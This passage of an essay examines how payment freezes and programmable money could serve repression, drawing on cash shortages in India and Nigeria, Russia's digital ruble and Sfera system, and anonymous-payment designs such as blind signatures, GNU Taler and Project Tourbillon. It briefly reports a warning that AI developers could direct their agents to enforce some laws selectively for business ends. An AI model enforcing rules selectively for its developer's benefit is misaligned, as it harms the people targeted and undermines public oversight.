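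The two studies differ on whether machines replace enforcers. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces with more AI hired fewer people afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Xu found that surveillance raised spending on police and courts, even without counting the cost of the system itself. The obvious explanation is that a system that finds more opponents creates more work for the people who arrest and try them. Face recognition can identify a protester, but people still have to arrest and jail her, whereas a payment system can both identify and punish her. The possibility that programmable money could replace enforcers therefore deserves to be taken seriously, despite the lack of direct evidence.

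Russia has come close to combining programmable money with AI monitoring. Sania and colleagues describe Sfera, a face-recognition system that the Moscow metro introduced to make paying for journeys easier. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also detained former protesters ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place. Police used the payment system to identify these people, but officers still had to detain them in person. Sania and colleagues stress that none of the systems they studied needed very capable AI to be useful for repression.

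### What blocking payments costs a ruler

A government that cuts people off from their money also loses tax revenue. Someone who can't receive wages pays no income tax, and her landlord and local shops lose income too. If a government did this to a tenth of its workers, it would lose roughly a tenth of its tax revenue from wages, and more if local businesses failed as a result.

The loss of work and tax revenue is a strong reason not to block a large part of the population, but it hardly protects anyone from being singled out. Freezing 20 accounts costs the treasury almost nothing. A threat costs even less, because if one person in a hundred loses her account and the others comply out of fear, those 99 go on working and paying tax. The ruler's losses are large only if many people defy the threat.

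The economic cost of blocking payments could also become a weaker restraint over time. Davidson and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that taxes AI companies with today's oil states, which often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. Such a government could shut a large group out of the economy and lose little tax revenue. But as long as most revenue comes from people's work and spending, the economic cost remains one of the better protections against blocking payments on a massive scale.

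#### Why not just use prison?

A dictator whose loyal police force can already arrest his critics may still prefer to freeze their bank accounts, mainly because it is cheaper. Prison requires guards, cells and usually some sort of trial, while a freeze only requires adding a name to a list. A freeze also attracts less attention than an arrest, and the government can lift it the same day if the critic gives in.

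But freezing someone's account can't physically stop them. A woman whose account is frozen can still give a speech in the main square, and her friends can still feed her. If she carries on, the ruler has to send the police. Payment blocks are therefore best understood as an easy way to punish people whom the government would not otherwise have bothered to imprison. They could make repression reach many more people, but the ruler would still need a police force.

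#### When people know they are targets

Punishing people individually may also make them angrier than governments expect. *Knowing Is Disturbing* reports a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China. People who learned how the state controls them digitally became much less supportive of it, especially when they felt personally targeted. Their positive feelings fell much more than their negative feelings rose, which suggests that disappointment is more likely than revolt.

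In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), Xu argues that digital surveillance provokes less resentment than surveillance by people. Both make citizens afraid to take part in public life, but digital surveillance does less damage to their trust in each other and in the government because it doesn't send informers into their homes. An experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities supported this argument.

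These results are easier to reconcile for surveillance than for payments. A government can watch people's purchases for years without their noticing, but anyone whose payment is blocked finds out at the till, in front of other customers. A government that blocks payments therefore loses much of the advantage that Xu found in digital methods. It could disguise the block as a technical fault, but only for a short time, and people who think their card is broken have no reason to change their behaviour.

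### Three routes to concentrated power

How much control over money adds depends on who has it and what other power they already possess.

#### An elected leader who won't leave

An elected leader usually can't imprison his opponents without a trial, but he may be able to freeze their money before a court has heard their side. Canada's emergency order allowed accounts to be frozen without a judge's approval, and Nigeria's central bank could get approval from a judge who had heard only the bank's side. Tax and money laundering laws also give officials many reasons to investigate almost anyone.

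Selective enforcement by AI could do the most harm when it targets political donors. Software could search the financial records of everyone who gives to the opposition, find a late tax return or an unexplained transfer for many of them, and draft an order to freeze each of those donors' accounts. Each order might be lawful on its own, and no single case would show the abuse, which is that the governing party's donors were left alone. A freeze in the last month of an election campaign would also stop those donors from giving money before the vote, even if a judge lifted it afterward.

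Democracies have people who can stop such systems. Officials formally shut down only one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud. The city dropped it after audits for bias. Neither audits nor courts are guaranteed to work, since a leader who wants to stay in power would try to avoid independent audits, and courts can be slow.

Control of payments probably adds more to the ruler's power on this route than on the other two. It lets him weaken his opponents while the army and police would still refuse to act against them. But if he loses the election and wants to stay in power, he still needs armed people, or machines that can replace them.

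#### A dictatorship that becomes more stable

An established dictator gains less from automated enforcement because he already has prisons and a police force willing to use them. Payment records would help him identify his opponents, which is the problem Xu describes, and freezing accounts would be an easier way to punish minor ones. The results from China suggest that such tools make unrest less likely, but they don't show that any government would have fallen without them.

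A dictator's more dangerous rivals are insiders, and a central ledger could help or hurt him against them. If it let him control everyone's money directly, he could cut off the pay of a rebellious general and his soldiers within minutes. But anyone who seized the ledger in a coup could cut off the pay of the dictator's own guards. A dictator who doesn't trust his central bank might be safer with several separate payment systems, just as many dictators keep several armed forces so that no single one can overthrow them.

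#### A company or a foreign state in control

A company has no police or prisons, so almost the only way it can punish people is to cut off their services. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI developers could direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. If most of a country's banks bought their monitoring software from one such company, it could in principle decide whose payments all of those banks treated as suspicious. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers to guard against secret loyalties, and the same precaution would make sense for banks.

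Still, a company that controls payments has far less power than a government. It can shut people out of the payment system, but it can't tax or arrest them, and its own government can order it to stop. The more likely danger is that it threatens to exclude people to get its way on particular matters, such as a new regulation or a journalist's investigation.

A government has fewer reasons to hold back when it blocks payments in another country. It doesn't tax the people it cuts off, and they can't vote it out or march on its capital. American sanctions cut off the judges in The Hague because the card companies have to follow American law. The same networks could in theory refuse every card in a country at once. That could do enormous damage, but it wouldn't necessarily make people obey. The foreign government would have no officials there to give daily orders or check whether anyone followed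 them, and the country's own government would have every reason to help its people find another way to pay.

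## Whether people can use something else

If a government blocks people's money, they will look for another way to pay, whether the government is their own or a foreign one. Exit is the ability to live and trade with other money, and it limits what anyone can achieve by controlling one kind of money.

Suppose a woman has 1,000 a month in one bank account and needs 900 for necessities. If her bank freezes the account but her employer agrees to pay her in cash, the freeze is a nuisance. If she can get cash only by giving somebody 10% of it, she still has the 900 she needs. If she has to give up 20%, she has 800 and must borrow, go without or give in. The threat of a freeze can therefore work even when people have an alternative, if it costs more than they can afford.

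### Six alternatives and their limits

| Alternative | Wages | Rent | Taxes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | If the employer agrees | If the landlord agrees | Only where the tax office takes it | Getting notes without a working account |
| Foreign currency | Mostly informal work or money from abroad | Where landlords distrust the national currency | Rarely | Supply, and bans on using it |
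| Cryptocurrency | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Few sellers take it, and exchanges know their customers' names |
| Barter | Food or lodging in return for work | Work for the landlord | No | Each side must want what the other offers |
| Credit from acquaintances | No | For a few weeks or months | A loan can cover a bill | The lender needs the money back |
| A relative's account | If the employer will pay into it | Yes | Often | An official can freeze that account too |

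Cryptocurrency, the alternative that enthusiasts mention most, buys very little directly. Glenbrook's *European Central Bank* reports that fewer than 1% of euro-area businesses accept it in person and only 0.2% accept it online. Most holders would have to sell it for ordinary money before buying food.

Taxes are hard to pay in anything else because the state decides what it accepts. This may matter little to one person with a frozen account, since a government that wants revenue has a reason to let tax payments through, as Russia does for people on its list of "terrorists and extremists". It matters more when a whole population is affected, because anyone who owes tax in the national currency has to earn some of it.

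Wages are usually the bigger problem, as they were for Vladimir, the blogger on the Russian list whom employers would pay only by card.

### India's missing banknotes

At 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes (about $7.50 and $15) would cease to be legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86% of the cash in circulation. People could deposit the old notes in a bank but, with a few exceptions, could not spend them. To keep the plan secret, the authorities had printed few replacements, so the country's usable cash fell by 75% overnight. The government said it aimed to fight untaxed money, corruption and forgery.

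*Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues) measured the damage by comparing districts. In December the median district had 42% as much cash as before the announcement, while the best-supplied tenth had at least 70%. The central bank did not know exactly where the old notes had been, and logistics largely decided where the new ones went, so how many a district received had little to do with how its economy was already doing. This makes the comparison unusually convincing.

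Quarterly GDP figures do not directly measure India's informal businesses, which depend most on cash, so the researchers used a monthly household survey of about 110,000 adults and satellite measurements of light at night. Output fell by roughly 4 percentage points more in a district that was very short of notes than in a well-supplied one. Adding up the districts, they estimated that the shortage lowered national economic activity by at least 3% in November and December. The effect faded over the next few months as new notes arrived.

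That loss is serious but very small compared with the 75% fall in cash. Between October and December, card payments in shops rose about sixfold and payments from e-wallets doubled. Both grew faster where notes were scarcer. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues suggest that shopkeepers may also have given informal credit or kept accepting the old notes, but the researchers measured only the electronic payments.

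India's experience shows how quickly people can change the way they pay. But Indians were moving into money that banks can see and freeze, and most still had full use of their cards. A person whose accounts are frozen has to move from bank money into cash, and Indian banks' weekly withdrawal limit (20,000 rupees, or $300, at first) would have mattered more to her than the new e-wallets.

### Nigeria's unused eNaira and the cash shortage

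Nigeria launched Africa's first CBDC, the eNaira, in October 2021. *Nigeria's eNaira, One Year After* (Ree, 2023) found that people had downloaded about 860,000 personal wallets roughly a year later, equal to 0.8% of the country's active bank accounts. In an average week, people made about 14,000 payments, so at least 98.5% of wallets went unused that week.

Ree explains the slow start partly by network effects. Shops have little reason to accept a wallet that customers don't use, which in turn gives customers little reason to start using it. In Ree's model, the number of users grows by itself once it passes a tipping point, but below that point it shrinks back to a small group.

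The central bank soon gave Nigerians a strong reason to try the eNaira by causing a shortage of cash. In October 2022 it announced new 200-, 500- and 1,000-naira notes and told people to hand in the old ones by the end of January. It wanted to promote digital payments and to make vote-buying and kidnapping for ransom harder. LSE's *Going digital could help avert another cash crisis in Nigeria* (2023) reports that the authorities took about 1.9 trillion naira of old notes out of circulation but printed only 300 billion in new ones. According to Monye's *Why Nigeria's Controversial Naira Redesign Policy Hasn't Met Its Objectives* (2024), cash in circulation fell by 70%, from about 3.3 trillion naira in October to 982 billion in February. That drop was more than 700 times the 3 billion eNaira the central bank had issued.

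The shortage brought the eNaira new users. The Conversation's *Nigeria's digital currency has had a slow start* (2023) cites a reported 13 million wallets, 12 times as many as in October 2022, and transactions worth 22 billion naira so far that year. That is about 1,700 naira ($3.70) per wallet, so most people must have used theirs very little.

Ordinary bank transfers were far more important. In the first quarter of 2023, Nigerians made more than three times as many instant transfers as a year earlier and about seven times as many mobile payments, according to figures in eBusiness Weekly. TechCabal's *Did the naira scarcity improve adoption of digital payments in Nigeria?* examines why electronic transactions fell for two months in a row. Both can be true because Nigerian payments peak every December and drop in the new year.

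The payment system could not handle the extra traffic, and many transfers failed. The creative director of a clothing company told BusinessDay that 90% of vendors would accept a transfer, but that most made the customer wait until the money arrived. In Lagos, agents were charging up to 10% of the sum to hand out cash, according to Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria is not ready for a cashless economy*. TechCabal's *Killing cash in Nigeria* (2023) describes small businesses that let customers buy now and pay later. Nigerian Breweries, which made about 80% of its retail sales in cash, had its worst February in fifteen years.

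People in the countryside had fewer alternatives. *Nigeria* (Opitz-Stapleton, Alasia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with herders and farmers in two rural communities in February and March 2023. Some sold animals cheaply because buyers had no banknotes, and others sold on credit and then struggled to collect the money. In one of the communities, most interviewees had no bank account, and some made payments through relatives and friends who did. People there could find nobody to borrow from, and some went to bed hungry. The cash shortage was only part of the cause, because floods in one area and a dry season in the other had already made food scarcer.

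Loans between neighbours, like the swaps that get round spending rules, depend on other people still having money to spare. If a freeze covered half the town, there would be only one possible lender for each person who needed help.

The government backed down and let people keep using the old notes. By April cash in circulation had recovered to 2.4 trillion naira, and it reached 5.73 trillion in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Inflation accounts for much of the later increase. The central bank is now rethinking the purpose of the eNaira, which "struggled as a wallet", according to Eleanya's *CBN's Payments Vision 2028 gives the eNaira a lifeline* (2026).

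A ruler who abolished cash to trap his opponents would also hurt his supporters and the businesses that sell to them. The Indian and Nigerian cash shortages suggest that the harm would be severe and immediate. People are more likely to lose their alternatives gradually, without anyone ordering it.

### Who uses the digital ruble?

Russia's central bank had planned for 60,000 digital currency wallets by the end of 2026, but Russians opened 290,000 in the first two months, according to Alexander Bakhtin, an investment strategist quoted by the news site Lenta.ru. All users together, including about 16,000 companies, made only 235,000 transactions in that time, fewer than one per wallet, and the most common was putting money into the wallet. Bakhtin adds that the number of wallets opened fell from about 7,000 a day in September to 3,000 a day in October.

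*"Известия": цифровым рублем обзавелись более 300 тысяч граждан и организаций РФ* (Алешин, 2026) reports that the main obstacle to adopting the digital ruble is the lack of any financial benefit.

Losing a wallet would matter much more if the state paid wages or benefits only in digital rubles. Bakhtin lists state benefits with rules on how they can be spent among the uses that might make the currency attractive. Use of the currency could then grow along with the state's power over the people who depend on it.

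### How cash disappears without a ban

Cash use varies widely between countries. In Nigeria's informal economy, which employs most workers, people make about 90% of payments in cash. In the euro area, cash accounted for 52% of in-store payments in 2024, down from 59% in 2022, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) release reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). Its share by value was 39%, because people use it mainly for small purchases. Sweden is close to cashless. Monye puts cash there at 1% of GDP, though this figure measures the notes and coins in circulation rather than payments, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

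The decline in cash use can reinforce itself, because handling cash has fixed costs. Suppose a café takes 3,000 payments a month and spends €150 on change, insurance and trips to the bank. Each cash payment costs it 10 cents to handle if half the payments are in cash, but €5, more than the price of a coffee, if only one in a hundred is. Ree notes that shops have more reason to go fully electronic as fewer customers use cash.

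A cash machine costs about as much to run whether 50 people use it in a day or 500, so banks have a reason to close the quieter ones. Customers then have to travel further for notes and carry fewer of them, which reduces business at the remaining machines. Each person who switches to a card for convenience therefore makes cash a little harder to use for others, including people who may one day have no other way to pay.

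There are signs that cash is getting harder to obtain in very different economies. nocash.ro (2025) reports that people in the euro area found it harder to get cash in 2024 than before. *Cardoso attributes scarcity of N100, N200 notes to digital payment growth* (Nwafor, 2026) reports that Nigeria's central bank governor has blamed a shortage of these notes partly on the growth of digital payments and partly on inflation.

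Yet the decline is not inevitable. Banque de France's *Cash remains most widely accepted payment method in euro area* (2026) reports that 92% of companies with physical points of sale in retail, hospitality and entertainment accepted cash in 2026, up from 90% in 2024. Crowdfund Insider's *Cash is King* reports that cash acceptance in the same ECB survey ranged from 99% in Greece and Italy to 76% in Cyprus. Acceptance of mobile payments rose from 36% to 68%, so companies were mostly adding mobile payments without dropping cash. Some countries also protect cash by law.

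### The same freeze in two countries

Imagine that an official freezes all the accounts of a woman who organises protests. Her brother is willing to help. Each month she needs 900 for necessities, including 500 for rent, and makes about 60 small purchases. In one country, people make a third of their purchases in cash, and nearly every shop takes it. In another, almost nobody pays in cash, and most shops refuse it.

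Her employer pays by bank transfer in both countries, so she loses her wages in both unless he agrees to pay her another way. Her brother can transfer the rent to her landlord. Cash makes little difference to either problem.

The countries differ in the 60 small purchases. In the first country, her brother makes one withdrawal of 400 and gives her the cash. His bank sees only that withdrawal, and she can shop where and when she likes. If the official freezes his account too, any friend can make one withdrawal for her instead.

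In the second country, someone else has to pay every time. She can borrow her brother's card, but each of the 60 payments is recorded under his name, with the shop and the time. A model that looks for unusual behaviour might flag that a man who lives alone has begun buying groceries for two, on opposite sides of the city. The official can then freeze his account as well, which gives her friends a good reason not to lend her their cards.

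So in the first country the order leaves her short of income, but she can still buy food and a train ticket. Under the same order in the second country, she needs someone else's permission for every purchase. Casual work paid in cash is also easier to find in the first country, though Vladimir's experience suggests she shouldn't count on it.

In the first country, she is protected because shops accept cash and her brother can withdraw it. The share of purchases other people make in cash matters mainly because it keeps both possible. If that share fell to a tenth but every grocer still had to take cash, she would be nearly as well off.

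### Signs that exit is closing

The number of people with a state digital wallet is a poor warning sign, as Nigeria's 13 million barely used wallets show. Four other things are more informative, and governments or researchers could measure all of them:

- **Where people can spend notes.** The share of grocers, pharmacies, landlords and transport companies that take cash matters more than the average for all businesses, since nobody needs a cocktail bar to survive a freeze.
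- **What it costs to get notes.** This includes fees, the distance to the nearest cash machine and limits on withdrawals. A fee of 10%, as in Lagos, would use up all the spare income of the woman with 1,000 a month.
- **How people can receive income.** Exit narrows when employers and benefit offices will pay only into an account in the recipient's own name, and narrows much further if that account must be on one state-run ledger.
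- **What happens to helpers.** If banks block payments made on behalf of someone whose account is frozen, or the state punishes those who make them, relatives' accounts stop being an alternative.

In 2024, euro-area consumers were using less cash and finding it harder to get, but nine in ten shops still accepted it. Acceptance in shops may be among the last things to change. By the time grocers begin to refuse cash, many people may already have no way to get it except through an account that someone else can freeze.

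## Payment systems that hide who pays

Digital money could offer some of the protection that cash gives a person whose accounts are frozen. Cryptographers have known since the early 1980s how to build a payment system that hides the payer's identity from everyone, including the bank that issues the money. Several designs now exist, and they don't all prevent the same kinds of coercion.

### Promises and mathematics

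China's central bank offers privacy by promise for small e-CNY payments: the operator has information about who paid, or could get it, and promises not to use it. Under privacy by mathematics, the operator never receives anything that identifies the payer, so a new government that seized every record still could not learn who bought what.

Nijsse and Pinto (2026) make a similar distinction in *Central Bank Digital Currencies: Where is the Privacy, Technology, and Anonymity?*, where they want privacy claims to be "verifiable properties rather than assurances". The reason, according to Goodell, Al Nakib and Aste (2025) in *Retail Central Bank Digital Currency*, is that people cannot check how an organisation uses their data after collecting it.

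### How a bank can sign a coin it has not seen

The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the main technique in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983). BIS's *Project Tourbillon* (2023) compares it to a notary's embossing stamp. A customer writes a serial number on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. The notary stamps the slip through the envelope. When the customer takes the slip out, it has a valid stamp and a number that the notary never saw.

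In the digital version, the bank signs with a private key that only it knows, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *How to Issue a Central Bank Digital Currency* (Chaum, Grothoff and Moser, 2021) gives the formulas for RSA, a common signature method. After each step of the arithmetic, the computer divides by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps the remainder.

Suppose the bank's keys for €1 coins have modulus 33, public exponent 3 and private exponent 7. Edith, the pharmacy customer, wants one of these coins.

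1. Her phone picks a coin number, 5, and a secret blinding factor, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. It sends the bank only the 7.
2. The bank takes €1 from Edith's account and signs the 7 by raising it to the power of 7. The remainder is 28, which it sends back.
3. Her phone divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14. This is the bank's signature on coin 5.
4. When Edith spends the coin, anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

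```
blind:     5 × 2³ = 40       remainder 7
sign:      7⁷ = 823,543      remainder 28
unblind:   28 ÷ 2 = 14
check:     14³ = 2,744       remainder 5, the coin number
```

Step 3 works because the two exponents cancel. Cubing a number and then raising the result to the power of 7 gives back the original number (as a remainder), so the 2³ that Edith's phone multiplied in comes out of the bank's calculation as 2, which is removed by dividing by 2.

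The bank saw 7 and 28 at the withdrawal, and it sees 5 and 14 when the pharmacy hands in the coin. It can't connect the two pairs, because every usable coin number would have produced a 7 with the right blinding factor. Coin 13, for example, would have done so with a blinding factor of 4. Even with unlimited computing power, the bank could not tell which coin Edith withdrew, because the 7 fits all of them equally well.

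The toy version would be worthless as money, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private exponent. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer might one day factor those too, which would let a thief forge coins but would not reveal who had spent the genuine ones.

In practice, the bank could still identify Edith's coins in two ways. It could secretly use a special key for her and recognise her coins later, so wallets need to check that everyone is getting the same published keys. It would also know whose coins they were if Edith were the only person who withdrew any that month. The mathematics hides her among the other users, so it works only if there are plenty of them.

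### A hidden payer and a visible payee

GNU Taler is a free software payment system built on Chaum's idea, and the 2021 proposal by Chaum and colleagues adapts it for a central bank. One of those colleagues, Moser, works for the Swiss National Bank, which had no plans to issue a retail CBDC. Edith's bank identifies her when she withdraws coins, much as it would at a cash machine, but nobody identifies her when she pays. Her phone uses the coin to sign the sales contract. The pharmacy passes the coin to its bank, which passes it to the central bank.

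The central bank then has to check that the coin has not already been spent. A digital coin is only a number, so Edith could copy it and spend it again, which cryptographers call double-spending. To prevent this, the central bank keeps a list of spent coins and rejects any coin already on it. The check takes a few hundred milliseconds and requires an internet connection. In tests with an earlier prototype, each payment cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

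The pharmacy doesn't have this privacy, because its bank records everything it earns. It therefore can't hide sales from the tax office, which GNU Taler's *Features* presents as an advantage over cash.

Giving change could let people hide income. If Edith pays €7 with a €10 coin, the central bank signs new coins for the other €3, and she could try to have it sign coins that belong to her plumber. He would then have income that no bank had recorded. To prevent this, her wallet must derive the new coins from the old one, so that she can always spend them too and the plumber can't rely on them. To check that it has, the central bank has the wallet prepare several versions, say three, and inspects all but one, chosen at random. If they are correct, it signs the one it didn't inspect. Someone who tampers with one of three versions succeeds a third of the time and otherwise loses the money.

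Payments under this design don't name the payer, so an official can do little through them to stop a critic from buying a train ticket. He would have to make the railway check identity cards instead, as Chinese railways do. He also can't search the payment records for people who have paid a particular lawyer or bookshop. Each coin has its own number, so no recurring code links one person's purchases. Researchers who identified people from four card payments needed such a code.

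He can still block the payee. If the critic's movement collects donations, its bank can close the account, and supporters' coins can then no longer be turned into usable money. The payment companies' blockade of WikiLeaks would have stopped donations through Taler too if WikiLeaks had been unable to find a bank. If a merchant's income looks unusual, the authorities can also inspect the contracts behind it, and a contract with a delivery address would show who the buyer was.

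The design does make it easier for other people to help. The brother in the country without cash could withdraw 400 in coins straight to his sister's phone instead of paying by card for each of her 60 small purchases, and his bank would see one withdrawal. Chaum and colleagues describe a change that would prevent such transfers by tying each withdrawal to a long-term identity key. They doubt it is worth the risk, since a customer who failed to protect that key could lose both her privacy and her coins, but a government that wanted to isolate people might make the change anyway.

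Taler can already legally handle payments in Swiss francs, according to It's FOSS's *Digital Payment System GNU Taler Gets Green Light to Operate in Switzerland*. GNU Taler's *Getting ready to operate Taler in Germany* (2026) reports that GLS Bank was going to issue the electronic money there but dropped out in January 2026 for reasons unrelated to Taler. The project is now founding its own company, which has yet to apply for a licence. Because the operator needs a licence, a government that dislikes private payments can refuse to grant one and doesn't need to break the cryptography.

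### Project Tourbillon

The BIS built two prototypes to test whether blind-signed coins could handle many payments. It used one central bank, four fictional commercial banks and coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. Customers had to pass an identity check at a bank before they could withdraw coins. The central bank could monitor the total money in circulation but saw no personal data.

The first prototype follows the 2021 proposal. Its weakness is that someone who stole the central bank's private key could forge coins, and the bank might not notice, because it lists only spent coins.

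The second prototype instead lists every valid unspent coin, so forged coins can be detected. To keep the central bank from learning who owns the listed coins, wallets send their coin numbers through a mix network, a chain of five computers that each shuffle the whole batch. Nobody can undo the shuffling as long as at least one of the five keeps its order secret. BIS warns that a commercial bank and the central bank, working together, could still guess who paid by comparing the times and denominations of withdrawals with later payments. Detecting forgeries this way therefore makes the payer's privacy depend partly on other people's honesty.

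| | Payments per second, first prototype | Payments per second, second prototype | Time for one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cryptography (RSA) | 2,452 | 2,269 | About 1 second |
| Cryptography meant to resist quantum computers | 11 | 20 | More than 5 seconds |

At the payment rate assumed earlier, a country of 50 million people would make an average of about 270 payments per second. Both prototypes could handle that, and busier periods too, with ordinary cryptography, but neither comes close with quantum-resistant cryptography. The quantum-resistant version would mainly protect the central bank against forgery, since RSA blinding already hides the payer from quantum computers.

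Tourbillon covered only payments from customers to shops. The BIS left offline payments to later work, along with most of what happens when a payment goes wrong. In the first prototype, for example, a dishonest shop could claim it never received the coins, and the customer would find it hard to prove otherwise.

### Paying without a connection

In an offline payment, money passes directly from one device to another. Nobody else can block it at that moment, which makes it the closest digital equivalent of handing over a banknote. But the seller can't ask the central bank whether the buyer has already spent the coin.

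*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) proposed letting people double-spend and then identifying them. In a simplified version, suppose Edith's account number is 1234. Her wallet splits it into two numbers whose sum ends in those digits, such as 7810 and 3424, and builds both into the coin in hidden form. When she pays, the shop asks to see one of the two, chosen at random. One number alone doesn't identify her, because it could belong to any account. If she spends the coin again and the second shop asks for the other number, the bank can add the two and identify her. With 20 such pairs in each coin, the chance that both shops ask for the same number from every pair is about one in a million.

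Honest payers keep their anonymity under this scheme, but the bank detects fraud only after the goods have gone. Chaum's *Achieving Electronic Privacy* (1992) describes a tamper-resistant chip that could prevent the fraud. The chip, called an observer, sits inside the customer's own device and approves each coin only once. The device controls everything that goes in or out of the chip, so the chip can't secretly report on her. Chaum contrasted this with cards that an organisation programs entirely, which could act as "Little Brothers" in people's pockets.

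Relying on chips is risky because people break into them. *The Proposed Design of the Digital Euro* (Gütschow and Lucke, 2025) cites successful attacks on all the major kinds, including SIM cards. A copied digital coin is exact, unlike most forged banknotes, and a hacked device could spend it any number of times. The paper also cites a 2002 proof that when parts of a computer network lose contact, the network can't both keep working everywhere and keep its records consistent. An offline currency must therefore sometimes refuse valid payments or sometimes accept invalid ones. Gütschow and Lucke would drop the offline digital euro or reserve it for emergencies.

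Offline payments in digital euros might not work in a power cut. Under the European Commission's 2023 draft, companies could not hold digital euros, so Gütschow and Lucke conclude that a shop would need an internet connection to convert an offline payment into bank money.

For someone facing coercion, the main question is who controls the device. If she can choose her own, an official cannot stop her from handing over coins while she is offline. If the state issues the chip and can update it whenever the phone reconnects, the state could make it stop paying after a certain date or stop working for a particular owner. She also needs a connection to load more money.

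### Proving that a payment is within a limit

Governments often want to cap anonymous payments. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way to enforce a cap without having someone add up what each person has spent. Such a proof convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose everyone may spend 1,000 a month anonymously. Edith's wallet keeps a running total, which the operator has signed without seeing. The total stands at 730 and she wants to pay 200. Her wallet must prove that the remainder, 1,000 − 730 − 200 = 70, is not negative. It writes 70 in binary, as 64 + 4 + 2, and seals each binary digit in a mathematical envelope. Without opening any envelope, it then proves that each contains a 0 or a 1 and that the digits add up to the correct remainder. If she tried to pay 300, the remainder would be −30, which no combination of those digits can produce, so her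 wallet could not make a valid proof.

After the payment, the operator blindly signs the new total of 930. Each total has a serial number that works only once, which stops Edith from reusing the old total. The operator learns that somebody stayed within the limit but not who it was.

*Offline Digital Euro* (2024) describes tokens that can pass between several people, using zero-knowledge proofs to hide earlier spenders from later ones. The system detects fraud afterwards. *Zero-Knowledge Proof (ZKP) Authentication for Offline CBDC Payment System Using IoT Devices* (2026) proposes using such proofs to authenticate offline payments on small, cheap devices.

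An operator could also use the same mathematics to exclude people, by requiring every wallet to prove that its owner is not on a blocklist. A critic on the list would be unable to pay, although the operator would never learn who had tried to buy what. Even when payers' identities are hidden, their ability to pay depends on what the operator makes them prove.

### Which acts each design prevents

The table shows which acts are possible for anyone who runs the system or can give it orders. The entries apply if the wallets work as described and each system has many users.

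| Design | Watch one person's purchases | Block a named payer at the till | Block a payee | Refuse wages or withdrawals | Expire all coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account or account-based CBDC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by cancelling balances |
| Taler and the 2021 proposal | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tourbillon, first prototype | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tourbillon, second prototype | Possibly, if the banks collude | No, unless they can link her to her coins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
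| Offline coins on a chip the issuer controls | Only if the chip keeps records | Yes, after an update | Not while offline | Yes | Yes |
| Payments with zero-knowledge proofs | No | Yes, if wallets must prove they are not on a list | Yes, if payees need a bank | Yes | Yes |
| Banknotes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, as India did with its largest notes |

The best designs come close to cash. Like cash, they stop an official from selecting people when they spend, but they don't protect money before it reaches the wallet. Wages normally arrive in an account under the worker's name, and her bank identifies her before she can withdraw coins. If an official orders the bank to freeze the account, she has only the coins already on her phone. If she needs 900 a month and has 300 in coins, they will last about ten days. These systems would have done little for Vladimir, the blogger on the Russian list,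 whose problem was getting paid at all.

Coins also expire. Chaum and colleagues would replace the signing keys every few months or years, partly to keep the list of spent coins from growing forever, and people would have to exchange old coins for new ones before a deadline. They note that a fee for the exchange would work like Silvio Gesell's charge on holding money. A government could abuse expiry by shortening the deadline or refusing exchanges, but if it can't tell who owns which coins, it has to do this to everybody, including its own supporters.

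### Crime and tax evasion

The oldest objection to these systems is that they would also attract criminals. Petersen and Poupard (1997) describe a "perfect crime" in which a blackmailer collects untraceable coins without being near the victim. Gütschow and Lucke worry that the offline digital euro could allow a modern version, in which criminals relay the signal between two distant phones to make them appear side by side, then extort small sums from many people at once.

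Taler makes payees visible, which solves much of this problem. A blackmailer who wants to turn coins into money has to deposit them at a bank that knows his name. As Chaum noted, the victim can also reveal her own secret numbers to have the coins stopped or traced. Criminals can still recruit money mules to open accounts for them, as they do now. The more serious drawback is political, because the visibility that exposes blackmailers and tax evaders also exposes an opposition party's treasurer.

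Another answer is "fair" electronic cash, in which a trustee can lift a suspect's anonymity. Tang and Si similarly recommend that central banks not hold the sole power to decrypt payment data. Dividing that power among several bodies makes abuse harder, but users must then trust those bodies instead of relying on mathematics for their privacy, because a government that controls all of them can identify anyone.

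International rules may prevent payers from staying anonymous. The BIS notes that the "travel rule" against money laundering, which requires payment firms to pass on information about the payer, could apply to CBDCs, but it did not examine the legal question.

### Lost phones and holding limits

A person who loses a phone that stores digital coins may lose the money, as she would if she lost a wallet of banknotes. Chaum proposed keeping backup copies, and Taler can restore a wallet from a backup, but this helps only if whoever has the phone hasn't already spent the coins. Some people would rather have a company hold their coins, but the company could then refuse to spend them, which brings back the control that the design was supposed to remove.

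Holding limits are a harder problem. Central banks fear that people would move their savings out of commercial banks and into CBDCs, especially during a crisis, so they want to cap how much CBDC each person can hold. Proposals for the digital euro have mentioned a cap of €3,000. To apply a cap to someone with accounts at several banks, the system has to recognise that the accounts are all hers. Gütschow and Lucke point out that the Commission's draft allows a central register of user identifiers for this purpose, and warn that the register could help to re-identify people.

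Goodell and colleagues suggest limiting withdrawals instead, since the bank already knows who is withdrawing. Chaum and colleagues mention this option too, and also suggest capping how many old coins each customer can exchange for new ones. This cap would require identifying people at the exchange, where an official could turn a critic away. A zero-knowledge proof could enforce a limit without identifying anyone at the till, but somebody would still have to check at the start that each person had only one allowance.

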